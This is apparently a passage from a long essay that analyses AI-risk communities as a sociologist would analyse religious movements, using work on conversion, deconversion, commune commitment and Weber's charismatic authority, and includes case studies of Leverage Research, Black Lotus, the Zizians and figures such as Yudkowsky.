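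Most of those respondents don't work on AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a 2020 survey of about 200 people closer to the subject, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). On one measure of the biggest influences on their work, organisations got about 40% of the credit, conversations with particular people 30%, and books and other writing 15%. On average, respondents first met these ideas at age 20.

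In a similar 2023 survey, 329 people listed the four main influences on their careers without being given options. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. Only 2% named the best-known online course in AI safety, though student groups also teach it.

Both surveys have the same gap as the Buddhist testimonies. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey mainly collected success stories and captured little about people who began moving toward this work and then turned away. The funder was also evaluating its own grants, so it has a large stake in the results. Asya's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, much of it to bring people into the field.

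Lofland and Stark's verbal converts usually took a few weeks or months to become total converts. The change can take much longer in AI safety. Asya tells the stories of eight people. One of them, Marius, was given Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He began doing safety research in 2022 and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Ryan, who now helps to run a research training programme, moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI. Others moved faster once they spent time with people in the field. Max went to California expecting to stay three days, but he stayed six weeks to help teach a course and got an internship.

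Asya picked these stories to argue for more recruitment, and an AI model wrote the summaries, so they aren't evidence of what is typical. But Asya says retreats and courses work because people who have been reading about AI risk online in a detached way meet others at the same stage of life and start to consider changing careers. This explanation closely resembles Lofland and Stark's seventh condition.

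### Is persuasion different from conversion?

A member could accept all of this and reply that people learn everything this way. Chemists also learn their subject from teachers and friends, and they aren't considered converts. Speed and emotion don't reliably distinguish conversion from persuasion, since Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe a newer approach in which researchers treat religious conversion as a gradual and rational search.

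The order in which people formed beliefs and social ties is more informative. Max decided in high school that human-level AI was coming and that it was important for it to go well. He didn't know then that anyone worked on the problem, so he can't have adopted the belief to fit in with AI safety researchers. Another effective altruist described nearly the opposite experience of joining a local group, liking it, and then growing anxious because the part about AI seemed weird. Miss Lee's own conversion in Korea also began with social ties. She enjoyed the founder's company so much that she moved into his home while she still "could not agree with the message intellectually".

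Lofland and Stark also describe a case in which belief faded after the friendships ended. A newly married student had grown close to Miss Lee and another member. His wife tried to accept the group but couldn't. One night he arrived in tears and said he was finished with it, though he still thought its message was probably true. Over the following months he stopped believing it. Nothing had refuted the prophecy, whose deadline was still several years away.

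If arguments sustain a belief in AI risk, someone who moves away from Berkeley and loses touch with her rationalist friends should keep about the same estimate of the chance of catastrophe until she learns something new. If her estimate falls steadily anyway, her friends probably helped sustain it. Researchers could test this by surveying people before and after they move, though they would have to account for movers also hearing less news about AI. No such study seems to exist.

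People can misremember or reinterpret what they used to believe, and dated forecasts help with this problem because a forecaster can't revise what he has already published. Eli Lifland attributed changes in his forecast dates partly to evidence and partly to the people he spent time with, which suggests that persuasion and social influence can both affect the same person.

### Doubting, drifting and quitting

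Snow and Machalek (1983) object to treating every member of a group as a convert, because members differ greatly in commitment. Leaving a group should likewise be distinguished from losing belief, since people can stay after they stop believing or leave while they still believe.

Helen Rose Ebaugh, a sociologist and former nun, interviewed 185 people who had given up an important role, including nuns, doctors and divorced people. In *Becoming an Ex* (1988), she describes four stages: first doubts, a search for alternatives, a turning point, and the building of a new identity as an "ex". Heinz Streib and colleagues later interviewed about a hundred people who had left religious groups in Germany and the United States. They use *deconversion* to mean a mixture of intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering, lost religious experience and departure from the community.

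Estimates of how many effective altruists leave are rough. In 2018 Joey Savoie, a charity founder, reviewed about forty acquaintances who had been committed effective altruists five years earlier and judged that roughly half had drifted away, or about 13% a year at a constant rate (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). One person's acquaintances may not be representative, and someone who had a child and stopped donating could count as having drifted. The review also did not measure belief in AI risk.

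Surveys of current members can't show how many people leave, because those who have left rarely answer them. *EA Survey 2020* found that people who joined earlier were more engaged, but it couldn't rule out that the less engaged early members had dropped out. Tracing everyone on the attendance list of an old conference would work better. Even a reliable figure would need a comparison, since strict religious groups often have high turnover too.

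Torres, the former transhumanist, is the best-known person to have rejected the whole outlook, and did so partly on moral grounds. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, had narrower doubts. In 2019 she argued that people had incentives to exaggerate how soon AGI would arrive. Two years later she published an unhappy account of her time at the institute on LessWrong, where members argued about it at length in the comments.

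Other people leave the work without publicly rejecting the belief. Rachel, another person in Asya's stories, took a semester off to study AI safety, decided she didn't want to do research, and went into web development. She later came back and founded The Curve, a conference about AI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because of his beliefs about AI risk. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. On 8 September 2026, he announced his resignation in a thread of seven posts and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the thread's views at 169 million within five days, 28 times the number for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

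Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave. Duncan (2026) adds in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that the shares would have vested two months later. Giving them up is good evidence that he was sincere, for much the same reason as the $5 that Harold Camping's followers accepted, but it is not evidence that he was right.

Coxon's former colleagues didn't shun him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger said he was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to paddo, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also agreed with most of what Coxon had said, but explained how Anthropic would continue developing AI.

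Coxon was easy to tolerate, though, because he had attacked the company on the basis of a belief that many of its staff share. We would learn more from how people reacted if a safety researcher resigned to say that the danger was imaginary. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball rightly complains that journalists hardly asked where beliefs like Coxon's come from. Coxon's posts don't make clear whether he was persuaded by colleagues, by arguments or by the models he worked on.

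### What leaving costs

In one doomsday group that Everton describes, 14% of the leaders' close relatives quit, compared with 25% of people related to those relatives and two-thirds of members with no family in the group. If AI risk communities work the same way, people whose partners and friends are all members will rarely leave, whatever they privately think.

Some members have many personal ties to lose by leaving. Adam, who works at Redwood Research, made most of his close friends in Harvard's AI safety group. Duncan, a hostile critic, describes the scene's friendships, marriages and organisations as thoroughly entangled. But nobody has measured how departures vary with the number of ties people had, and the many readers who follow the subject from elsewhere can leave just by no longer reading about it.

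Leaving can hurt or help a member's career. A researcher at a nonprofit that exists to prevent catastrophe has reason to keep quiet about growing doubts, especially if one funder worried about AI risk pays for much of the field. But AI companies value her skills and may pay her far more. Leaving puts housing at risk mainly for the minority who live with other members.

Jehovah's Witnesses tell members to avoid most contact with people the congregation expelled. AI risk communities have no comparable rule, and most have no membership to revoke. Taylor could publish her criticism on the community's main forum, and Garfinkel could attack Yudkowsky's record on another. Torres and former allies are much more hostile to each other. These cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that leavers can keep taking part in the community's discussions if they treat it as mistaken, and find this harder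 if they call it dangerous.

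## What binds members: sacrifice, shared living and ritual

Some groups deliberately make it hard to leave. In the 1960s, when young Americans were founding hippie communes, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied thirty American communes from the century before to find out why only a few had lasted. She counted a commune as successful if it survived for at least 25 years, about a generation, and nine did. Kanter argued that these nine had asked more of their members, in ways that made people want to stay.

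Rationalists and effective altruists also ask for money and career changes, and a minority live together. Their demands are mostly much lighter than those of Kanter's communes, but a few small groups that grew out of the rationalist scene asked for much more.

### Kanter's six mechanisms

Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, distinguished three reasons for staying in a commune. Members may have too much to lose by leaving, be fond of each other, or have accepted the group's rules as their own. Communes strengthened each reason with a pair of practices, one that loosened members' ties to their old lives and one that tied them to the group. Twaddle (1982), in *Group Mechanisms and Group Cohesion*, summarizes the fuller account in Kanter's 1972 book.

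| Mechanism | How it binds, according to Kanter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Members value the group more because it has cost them something | Giving up alcohol, tobacco, meat or sex |
| Investment | Members would lose what they have put in if they left | Signing over all property on joining |
| Renunciation | Members have few competing relationships | Leaving the commune's land less than once a year |
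| Communion | Members feel part of a whole | Taking turns at pleasant and unpleasant jobs |
| Mortification | Members give up their old, private sense of self | At Oneida, in New York, sitting in silence while others listed one's faults |
| Transcendence | Members find meaning in something greater than themselves | Taking a vow, and following a leader credited with special powers |

Kanter explained sacrifice by cognitive dissonance, the idea behind Festinger's theory of failed prophecy. In a 1959 experiment that Twaddle retells, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills put some people through an embarrassing initiation before they joined a discussion group, which turned out to be very boring. Those people rated the group more highly than people who had got in easily. (The large replication of 2024 that failed to support dissonance used a different procedure.)

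The differences between Kanter's successful and unsuccessful communes appear large, but only nine communes were successful. Members spent more than two-thirds of the day with the group in 63% of the successful communes, compared with 23% of the unsuccessful ones. Of the successful communes, 57% had special terms for outsiders, while none of the unsuccessful ones did. That 57% must be four out of seven communes with usable records, so a single commune could change the figure by fourteen points.

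*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) collects other scholars' objections to Kanter's study. Kanter counted the mechanisms each commune had but didn't measure how strong they were. If a commune practised celibacy at any time, she recorded it as celibate, even if it later abandoned the practice. A commune can also last 25 years without achieving anything its founders wanted. A more serious problem is that every commune in Kanter's sample that lasted 25 years was religious, as *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) notes. Her comparison therefore can't show whether the mechanisms or their faith kept these communes going.

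### Do costly demands keep a group together?

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) recorded the taboos and ritual requirements of 83 nineteenth-century American communes and analysed religious and secular communes separately. They theorized that strict demands signal commitment. Everyone in a commune is tempted to leave the work to others, but a person who has given up alcohol and worn the commune's uniform for years is probably committed to the group, so members can trust one another to do their share. Religious communes that demanded more of their members did last longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not.

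AI risk communities are mostly secular. If they work like the secular communes, asking more of members won't make the communities last longer, so a critic can't explain their survival just by listing their pledges and group houses.

AI risk communities may not work like secular communes, though. Bader and colleagues describe an argument by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that members of a secular commune expect a better life now and leave if they don't get one, whereas a religious commune can promise rewards after death. Someone who works to prevent human extinction doesn't expect an immediate reward either, and may put up with a bad job for the sake of people who haven't been born. In that respect, she is more like a member of a religious commune than a member of a secular one.

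Demands for sacrifice can also work without any shared belief. In a laboratory experiment published by Oxford University Press (2013), members of the groups that were costliest to join contributed about 85% of what they had to the group, compared with 35% in moderately costly groups and 15% in the least costly. This was partly because the cost kept out people who didn't mean to contribute. The experiment shows that sacrifice can sort generous people from selfish ones, but not that it could hold a group of atheists together for 25 years.

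Evidence from modern communes gives Kanter less support. Bader and colleagues traced 454 communes from 1995 to 2000, and 85 closed in that time. Religious communes survived more often than the others (86% against 78%), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as size, age and land ownership. Joining fees and income sharing made no significant difference to survival. The study could have missed a modest effect, because five years is a short period and the researchers left out 96 communes they couldn't trace, many of which had probably closed.

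Rubin and colleagues surveyed living communities and concluded that how a community makes decisions matters most to its success. But they measured success with thirteen questions about whether members were satisfied with how the community made decisions, so this result was almost guaranteed.

### Giving, working and living together

Effective altruism's clearest sacrifice is a pledge to give away at least 10% of one's income. Giving What We Can, the organisation that runs the pledge, had signed up about 10,000 people by 2025. Nobody knows how many of them keep it, because the organisation relies on pledgers to record their own donations, and many don't. In a hypothetical group of 100 pledgers, if 60 recorded their donations and 50 of those had given the full 10%, the true share keeping the pledge could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how many of the other 40 had also given the full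 10%.

The pledge isn't a legal contract, and people can withdraw from it. The Mormon church also asks for 10%, and it bars members who don't pay from its temples. An effective altruist who stops giving may lose some respect but isn't barred from anything. The pledge also isn't an investment in Kanter's sense, because members don't forfeit what they gave by leaving. A family that had signed its farm over to a commune would lose the farm if it left, but a pledger's money has already been spent on malaria nets and staying wouldn't preserve any claim to it.

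A career change comes closer to an investment, since someone who has spent six years on AI safety research can't get them back. But far fewer people change careers than read the blogs, and many who want a job in AI safety never get one. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed ten people connected with rationalist groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, 2025). The article describes working as a programmer and donating to AI safety and global health as a common rationalist career.

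Ordinary professions bind people at least as tightly. A surgeon spends more than a decade learning skills that have little use outside medicine, whereas a safety researcher can often get a better-paid job at an AI company. The shares that AI companies promise their staff may be the clearest example of Kanter's investment mechanism in the AI world. Jacob Coxon had to give some up when he resigned from Anthropic, as would employees resigning from many other technology companies.

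Protesters may sacrifice more. Rubin and colleagues cite research on the Plowshares movement, a group of radical Catholics who became more committed by risking their safety or giving up careers and relationships for the cause. Members of Stop AI who block a company's entrance take a similar risk, but there are very few of them.

Group houses are the closest these communities come to a commune. Only a minority of members live in one, and there seems to be no reliable count. Residents can usually move out as easily as from any other shared house, and many young people in expensive cities share houses without holding millenarian beliefs.

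Brennan's interviewees remembered Benton House, the first rationalist group house, for fairly ordinary things. One resident learned to drive and got his first programming job. Another wrote posts for LessWrong, helped someone immigrate, and once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok. But Mike Blume, who had arrived depressed and unemployed, got up in the morning thinking that "the lightcone depends on me getting out of bed" and learning to program. (*Lightcone* is rationalist slang for the whole future of the observable universe.) He later thought that nobody could live like that forever. At the house he found a cause larger than himself, which is what Kanter meant by transcendence, and gained the skills to support himself elsewhere.

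### Solstice, jargon and admitting mistakes

Secular Solstice is the community's best-known ritual. Since 2011, rationalists in several cities have met around midwinter to sing and listen to speeches. At many gatherings, the room gets darker as the speeches turn to death and danger, and then the lights come back. The largest gathering, in the San Francisco Bay Area, attracts a few hundred people, a small fraction of those who read the blogs.

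Regular ritual was more common in Kanter's successful communes than in the unsuccessful ones, but the successful communes also held meetings all year round. Solstice happens once a year, and attendance is voluntary. It includes a speech about human extinction, but attending takes about as much commitment as going to an office party or a school carol concert. The evening may mean a great deal to someone who already works and lives with other rationalists, but it's hard to see how it could bind anyone who has no other connection to them.

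Nearly everyone picks up the shared vocabulary, including people who have never met another member. Readers soon learn to say that they have "updated" instead of changed their minds, and to ask for a person's p(doom). Kanter thought special language helped separate a commune from the outside world. In these communities it may put off newcomers, but members can easily keep using it after they leave or while disagreeing with everyone else. Doctors and lawyers have at least as much jargon, and theirs has more effect because patients and clients have to pay someone who understands it.

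Public admission of error only superficially resembles mortification. Several effective altruist organisations publish lists of their mistakes, and the *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions. But a forecaster who admits that her date was too early has only to change the date, whereas at Oneida a committee or a whole room told a member what was wrong with his character, and he was expected to become a different person. Hospital doctors meet to discuss patients who died and what they should have done differently, which must be much more painful than correcting a forecast. Admitting mistakes in public also falls mainly to people who run organisations or publish forecasts, and ordinary readers can be wrong about AI for years without telling anyone.

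Transcendence is probably the strongest of the six mechanisms in these communities, because the cause is so large. Brennan writes that people who expect human extinction can find it hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist. Doctors and soldiers also find meaning in saving lives, but few of them think that everyone who will ever live depends on their work. Anyone the arguments convince can hold that belief, with or without a group, so it doesn't tie them to a particular one. A believer who falls out with the rationalists in Berkeley can keep trying to prevent extinction from somewhere else.

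### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of the human mind. Its researchers drew diagrams of one another's beliefs and goals, and practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. Brennan points out that someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship over a passing irritation. Some "debugging" sessions, meant to fix a person's mental problems, lasted six hours or more.

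Leverage had nearly all of Kanter's commitment mechanisms. Researchers lived together, and most of them socialized and dated within the organisation. Leverage provided their meals and transport and handled their mail. When the sessions caused a mental health crisis, Leverage looked after the person, who then depended on it even more. Some people felt helpless after leaving.

Researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that could pass between people. Over time many came to think that the occult was a real way to influence the subconscious, until even deciding who would fetch the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic. Brennan's interviewees described research groups in which everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator, rather than blaming one leader. They said other groups in the same organisation, such as one developing a cryptocurrency, stayed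 fairly normal.

Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. If strong mechanisms for binding members were enough to make a group last, Leverage should have been one of the most durable organisations in the rationalist world. Its collapse fits Sosis and Bressler's result for secular communes, although Leverage isn't a very clean example of a secular group because its members worried about demons.

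Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert, and took much of its outlook from a role-playing game called *Mage: The Ascension*. Its leader, Brent Dill, taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. According to Brennan, when a follower objected to something he had done, Dill would ask several others for their opinions, then send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Brennan calls Dill an "alleged rapist" and reports interviewees' accounts of sexual boundary violations and of people being coerced into taking drugs. The article cites no court ruling on these allegations.

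One interviewee thought the cynical outlook did more harm than the drugs or the sexual violations, because it took so long to trust people again. Another was grateful for part of his time there. Dill had put him in charge of building the camp, and after years in a dead-end job he found he could manage a dozen people through sixteen-hour days.

The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists around a blogger known as Ziz, have been linked to six violent deaths. The dead include two of the group's own associates, who were shot in confrontations, so the figure is not a count of murders by members. Brennan states as fact that Zizians stabbed their landlord with a katana and got into a shootout with police. The landlord, Curtis Lind, survived the stabbing and became the main witness in the case against several of them. He was later killed, allegedly by Maximilian Snyder. No court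 had convicted anyone of the killings when Brennan's article came out in August 2025.

Brennan thinks the Zizians acted violently because they believed in an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) in which one should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it seriously for years. Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, since it has no former members to interview. But Kanter's mechanisms don't easily explain the case of Snyder. He seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog, so if the allegation is true, shared living and group criticism can't have driven him to violence.

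### What set these groups apart

Vulnerability alone doesn't explain much. Many members of the groups that went wrong were mentally ill, traumatized or short of money, which makes it harder to leave. But Blume was also struggling when he came to Benton House, and he did well there.

Brennan found a clearer difference in how people spent their days. In groups that went wrong, members talked for hours about psychology and about each other. One interviewee recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that someone meant to let his comrades down. In groups that stayed healthy, people learned to program, wrote for the public or built something. People who write programs find out when they are wrong because the program fails to run.

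Kanter noticed something similar in the communes of the 1960s and 1970s. Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, a podcast on her book, explains that she distinguished *retreat* communes, whose members mainly wanted to get away from society, from *service* communes, which stayed in contact with society and tried to improve it. The service communes chose their members more carefully and lasted much longer. An AI safety organisation with outside users for its research looks like a service commune in this respect. A Leverage group that hoped to save the world but spent its days examining its own members looks more like a retreat commune.

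Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause of the trouble and that isolation made it worse. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever follows from a belief, and people with "agency", who will break ordinary rules to reach a goal. Someone with those values and a bad theory can do more damage than someone who holds the same theory but behaves like everybody else. Enormous stakes add to the danger. Dill, for example, persuaded some people that he would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, so almost any sacrifice to help him seemed worthwhile.

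### How typical they are

These groups aren't typical of rationalist life. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some seem to have harmed no one. If each had fifty members, a generous assumption, they would total about 300 people, whereas nearly 6,000 answered a survey of Scott Alexander's readers in 2025.

The wider rationalist community bears some responsibility for Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians, which drew members from it and took its ideas further than most people do. Brennan, who had personal ties to the community, concludes that such groups are partly a product of things rationalists would rather not give up. "By-product" seems the fairest word for Leverage and Black Lotus, but it is less certain that it fits the Zizians, because so little is known about how they lived.

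It also isn't clear that rationalists produce more of these groups than other people. One interviewee suspected they are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with an elaborate philosophical justification gets more attention than an ordinary one. The Bay Area has a long history of groups that became obsessed with how the mind works, most of them unrelated to AI. Brennan started from groups that had gone wrong and had only a few healthy ones for comparison. To find out whether the rationalist scene is unusually dangerous, researchers would have to compare the number of harmful groups in it with the number among, say, a similar number of yoga students or startup employees in the same city.

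The wider community may have increased members' isolation by keeping its distance. Kanter's communes needed rules to limit contact with outsiders, but Leverage's members lost some contact because they had to defend or apologize for their employer whenever they went to a rationalist party, so they went to fewer parties. Brennan advises people with a friend in such a group to keep having normal conversations, and not to attack the group or demand that the friend defend it.

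## Charismatic leaders and what replaces them

Brent Dill told his followers at Black Lotus what to do. Most people who have read Eliezer Yudkowsky have never received an instruction from him, so it is less obvious that he leads anyone. The German sociologist Max Weber drew distinctions that make it easier to judge whether Yudkowsky does.

### Weber's three types of authority

Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922; part one of *Economy and Society*) treats authority as the probability that a particular group of people will obey a command. People obey, in his sense, when they act on a command because it is a command, whatever they think of its content. Someone who wins people over through "skill in sport or in discussion" has influence but no authority.

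Weber sorted authority by the reason people accept it:

- *Legal authority* rests on rules. People obey a tax inspector because of the office, and only within its limits.
- *Traditional authority* rests on long custom, as with a hereditary chief.
- *Charismatic authority* rests on devotion to a person whom followers believe to have exceptional gifts, such as a prophet or a war hero.

Max Weber expected most real cases to mix his types of authority. In the charismatic type, authority depends on followers believing that the leader has an exceptional gift, whether or not the gift is real. They recognize it freely, but then regard this as a duty. The leader also has to keep proving the gift. Chinese emperors did public penance after floods and droughts, and might have to abdicate, because a disaster suggested that heaven had withdrawn its favour.

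A charismatic leader chooses helpers for their gifts, not their training. They have no salaries, careers or fixed rules, and they live on donations or plunder. If two people claim charisma, only one can be right, and the other has done wrong.

Weber thought charismatic authority could exist in its pure form only at the start of a movement. Followers want families and a steady income, and the leader eventually dies. Authority then passes from the leader to something more durable, a process Weber called *routinization*. Disciples may search for a successor with the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama. The leader may name a successor, or a ritual may attach charisma to an office, so that a priest's powers no longer depend on his character. Recruits face training and tests, precedents accumulate, and most of the helpers begin to earn a living from the cause.

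### Yudkowsky's early following

Yudkowsky's followers gathered around two long texts. The first, the Sequences, is a series of essays on reasoning and AI that he wrote for blogs in the late 2000s. The second, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, is a fan fiction of nearly 700,000 words in which Harry learns to think like a scientist. The New Atlantis calls it his primary means of recruiting people to his cause. In *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, 2025), the legal scholar Isaac Barnes May counts the novel, along with books by Nick Bostrom and two philosophers of effective altruism, as part of a canon like a religion's.

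A shared reading list is weaker evidence of charisma than what readers want from the texts, since economists and psychoanalysts have reading lists too. Several people told Brennan that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, and Brennan thinks that people drawn in by them often want a trustworthy authority. But Brennan reports that Yudkowsky shows little interest in being one. He has stayed out of community-building, including the first group house and the organisation that now runs LessWrong. He spends time with people who disagree with him and, apart from telling his fans to read his fiction, seldom tells them what to do.

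Weber's description fits the early institute better. Yudkowsky had taught himself AI and held no academic post, and the institute depended on donations. In 2005 he described the few brilliant people he needed to build an AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes him as saying he knew people who had understood his theory at the first attempt but still lacked the ability to work on the project. This idea of talent is close to Weber's view that charisma can be awakened and tested but not taught, and also to how some mathematics departments think about talent.

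Not all of the institute's donors were followers of Yudkowsky. The investor Peter Thiel gave it more than a million dollars. In 2025, according to Canopy Forum, he suggested in lectures in San Francisco that the Antichrist would be someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

### "Death with Dignity" and the only gamepiece

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published the "Death with Dignity" post. He wrote that his institute had not solved the alignment problem and that nobody else was going to. Since survival was unattainable, he argued, people should try to help humanity die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that doubling the odds earns one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 33% to 50% takes the odds from 1:2 to 1:1 and earns one bit, about the same as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%. On this scale, work that barely changes the chance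 of survival can still be worth doing.

He also told readers not to lie to keep others calm, bet everything on a desperate scheme, or run through the streets wailing. He told an imaginary questioner never to reason with expected utilities again, because it was "an art not meant for you". These instructions are about as close as his public writing comes to giving orders.

Some readers took it that way. One seriously asked what people on LessWrong could do to help with the new strategy, and another had been in tears. A colleague had to explain that the title was an April Fool's joke and that the institute had adopted no such policy, though the pessimism was real. Others rejected the advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed, but described Yudkowsky's attitude as depressing and recommended looking for any way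 humanity could still survive.

According to Weber, a charismatic leader who fails for long enough should lose his followers. Yet Yudkowsky had just announced two decades of failure, and Ben Garfinkel was worried that people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much. This may be because Yudkowsky's standing rests on having seen the danger early, so bad news makes him look more right. Weber's test is hard to apply to a leader who predicts defeat, though it works well for a general who promises victory.

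In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky claimed a rare gift and worried about who would succeed him. He complained that nobody else had written such a list, and concluded that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that". He added that only someone who could have written it unprompted was his peer. He said he had tried hard to replace himself before his health got worse.

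Some commenters objected to the claim. One replied that several researchers could have written the list but had better things to do. Another pointed out that they had been more pessimistic than Yudkowsky until recently, and had argued against his institute's plans on a mailing list in 2004. A third said the post had made them more optimistic, because they had noticed how vague the classic arguments were.

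### Public disagreement

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, published the best-known reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 points of agreement and 27 disagreements. Christiano agreed that there was a good chance powerful AI would deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that researchers would have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but thought they could learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He expected AI to become useful for safety research well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone.

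Christiano also criticized Yudkowsky personally, calling him wildly overconfident on some questions and recalling that he had wrongly bet against the discovery of the Higgs boson. Christiano saw no "particular reason to defer to Eliezer at all" about what a successful plan would look like, and he offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose.

Weber expected that when charismatic rivals competed, one of them would be in the wrong and have to atone. That did not happen here. Other researchers praised the reply in its comments, and Christiano remained one of the most respected people in the field.

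The comments also contain some of the better evidence of deference. One researcher had privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin* and was pleased to find that the list largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people were afraid of how others would react to their disagreement until Christiano went first, and told them to speak up. So the leader was asking for dissent, but at least one competent follower had kept quiet. The researcher may have been busy, but another commenter thought most readers had concluded that they should shut up because they weren't Yudkowsky.

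*Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that people should ask how cultish a group is, and where, instead of whether it is a cult. Its example is science, where journals hide authors' identities from reviewers to limit the influence of famous names. The essay gave Yudkowsky's readers a standard they could use against him, but it doesn't prove that they resist such influence, and a clever leader could gain by issuing warnings of this kind.

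People in the AI risk community have also challenged Yudkowsky's arguments. *Coherence arguments* featured prominently in a talk he gave in 2016. They start from a theorem about rational choice, which says that people with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, and infer that a very capable AI should behave as though it were maximizing a single quantity. Critics, including Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, replied that the theorem implies little or nothing about how real AI systems will behave. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* observes that people seldom seem to use these arguments now. This decline suggests that his followers were not simply obeying him.

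Many people who work on AI risk also give lower probabilities of catastrophe than Yudkowsky does. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an informal poll of 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk, reported median estimates of 20% and 30% for two versions of the question. People at Yudkowsky's institute gave much higher figures, perhaps because they deferred to him or because only people who already agreed with him wanted to work there. In February 2026, nearly four years after "Death with Dignity", 59 prominent people in the field answered a similar question, and half of them put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 at 25% or less. The organizers had invited them partly for their views, so they aren't a representative sample. Still, if they had taken their beliefs from Yudkowsky, their estimates would have been close to 100%.

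Most of Yudkowsky's readers therefore seem not to obey him. Garfinkel worried mainly about newcomers, who may not know how much the experts disagree. He also described *deference cascades*, in which people defer to others who have themselves deferred. Someone who has never read Yudkowsky could pick up his pessimism from three friends and think that each had reached it independently.

### Altman and Sutskever

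Charisma is harder to detect in company founders, because employees who follow their orders may be doing so for the salary. Sam Altman wrote in 2013, before OpenAI existed, that the most successful founders want to build "something closer to a religion" and find that starting a company is the easiest way to do it. The journalist Karen Hao opened *Empire of AI*, her book about OpenAI, with the remark. Altman was writing about start-ups in general, and the remark is better evidence of what he admired in founders than of how his staff regarded him.

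Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, behaved more like one of Weber's prophets. Hao reported that Sutskever led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI" and, at a retreat for the company's leaders, burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals. Employees who joined in may have been devoted to him or just enjoying a party.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, used its legal power to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Sutskever changed sides and signed their letter, and Altman returned within days. Personal loyalty may have defeated legal authority, but the dismissal also endangered a sale of shares that would have made many employees rich. Weber knew that people often obey out of self-interest, and here nobody can separate that from devotion. Sutskever's chants had not given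 him a following that would stand by the board's decision. He left in 2024, and the company carried on without him.

### From disciples to salaries

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has changed its work and its management while he has remained its best-known figure. MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy instead of technical research, and Malo Bourgon became its chief executive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urged governments to stop the development of superintelligence by treaty. A treaty would have what Weber called legal authority, and it would bind people whether or not they had heard of Yudkowsky or Soares.

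The institute still asks donors for a good deal of trust. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one of its representatives said that its record was a poor guide for donors because it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, though they could look at the book as one example of how it handled something new. Weber's prophets also lived on voluntary gifts, but so do many charities that have no charismatic leader.

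Elsewhere in the field, money comes mostly from institutions. Coefficient Giving has paid for university groups, and Canopy Forum reports that it offered student organizers up to $80,000 a year. Weber thought most disciples would eventually "make their living" from the calling, and that a paid clergy would separate from the laity who supported it. May concedes that the AI communities have no trained clergy. They do have full-time researchers, supported in part by readers and donors.

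A funder can have power over researchers without having the authority a prophet has over followers. Weber gives the example of a big bank that forces smaller banks into a cartel. The bank has power over them, but no authority unless it can issue orders that they will obey because they are orders. A funder that pays for one kind of safety research and turns down another can reshape the field in much the same way, even if every applicant thinks the funder is wrong.

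Career advisers and student groups have also taken over much of the recruiting. In the 2023 survey of career influences, university groups and 80,000 Hours each came up about twice as often as Yudkowsky's writing. In 2005 Yudkowsky was looking for people with a rare gift. Fellowships now select applicants and train them to run experiments, which an ordinary good programmer can learn to do.

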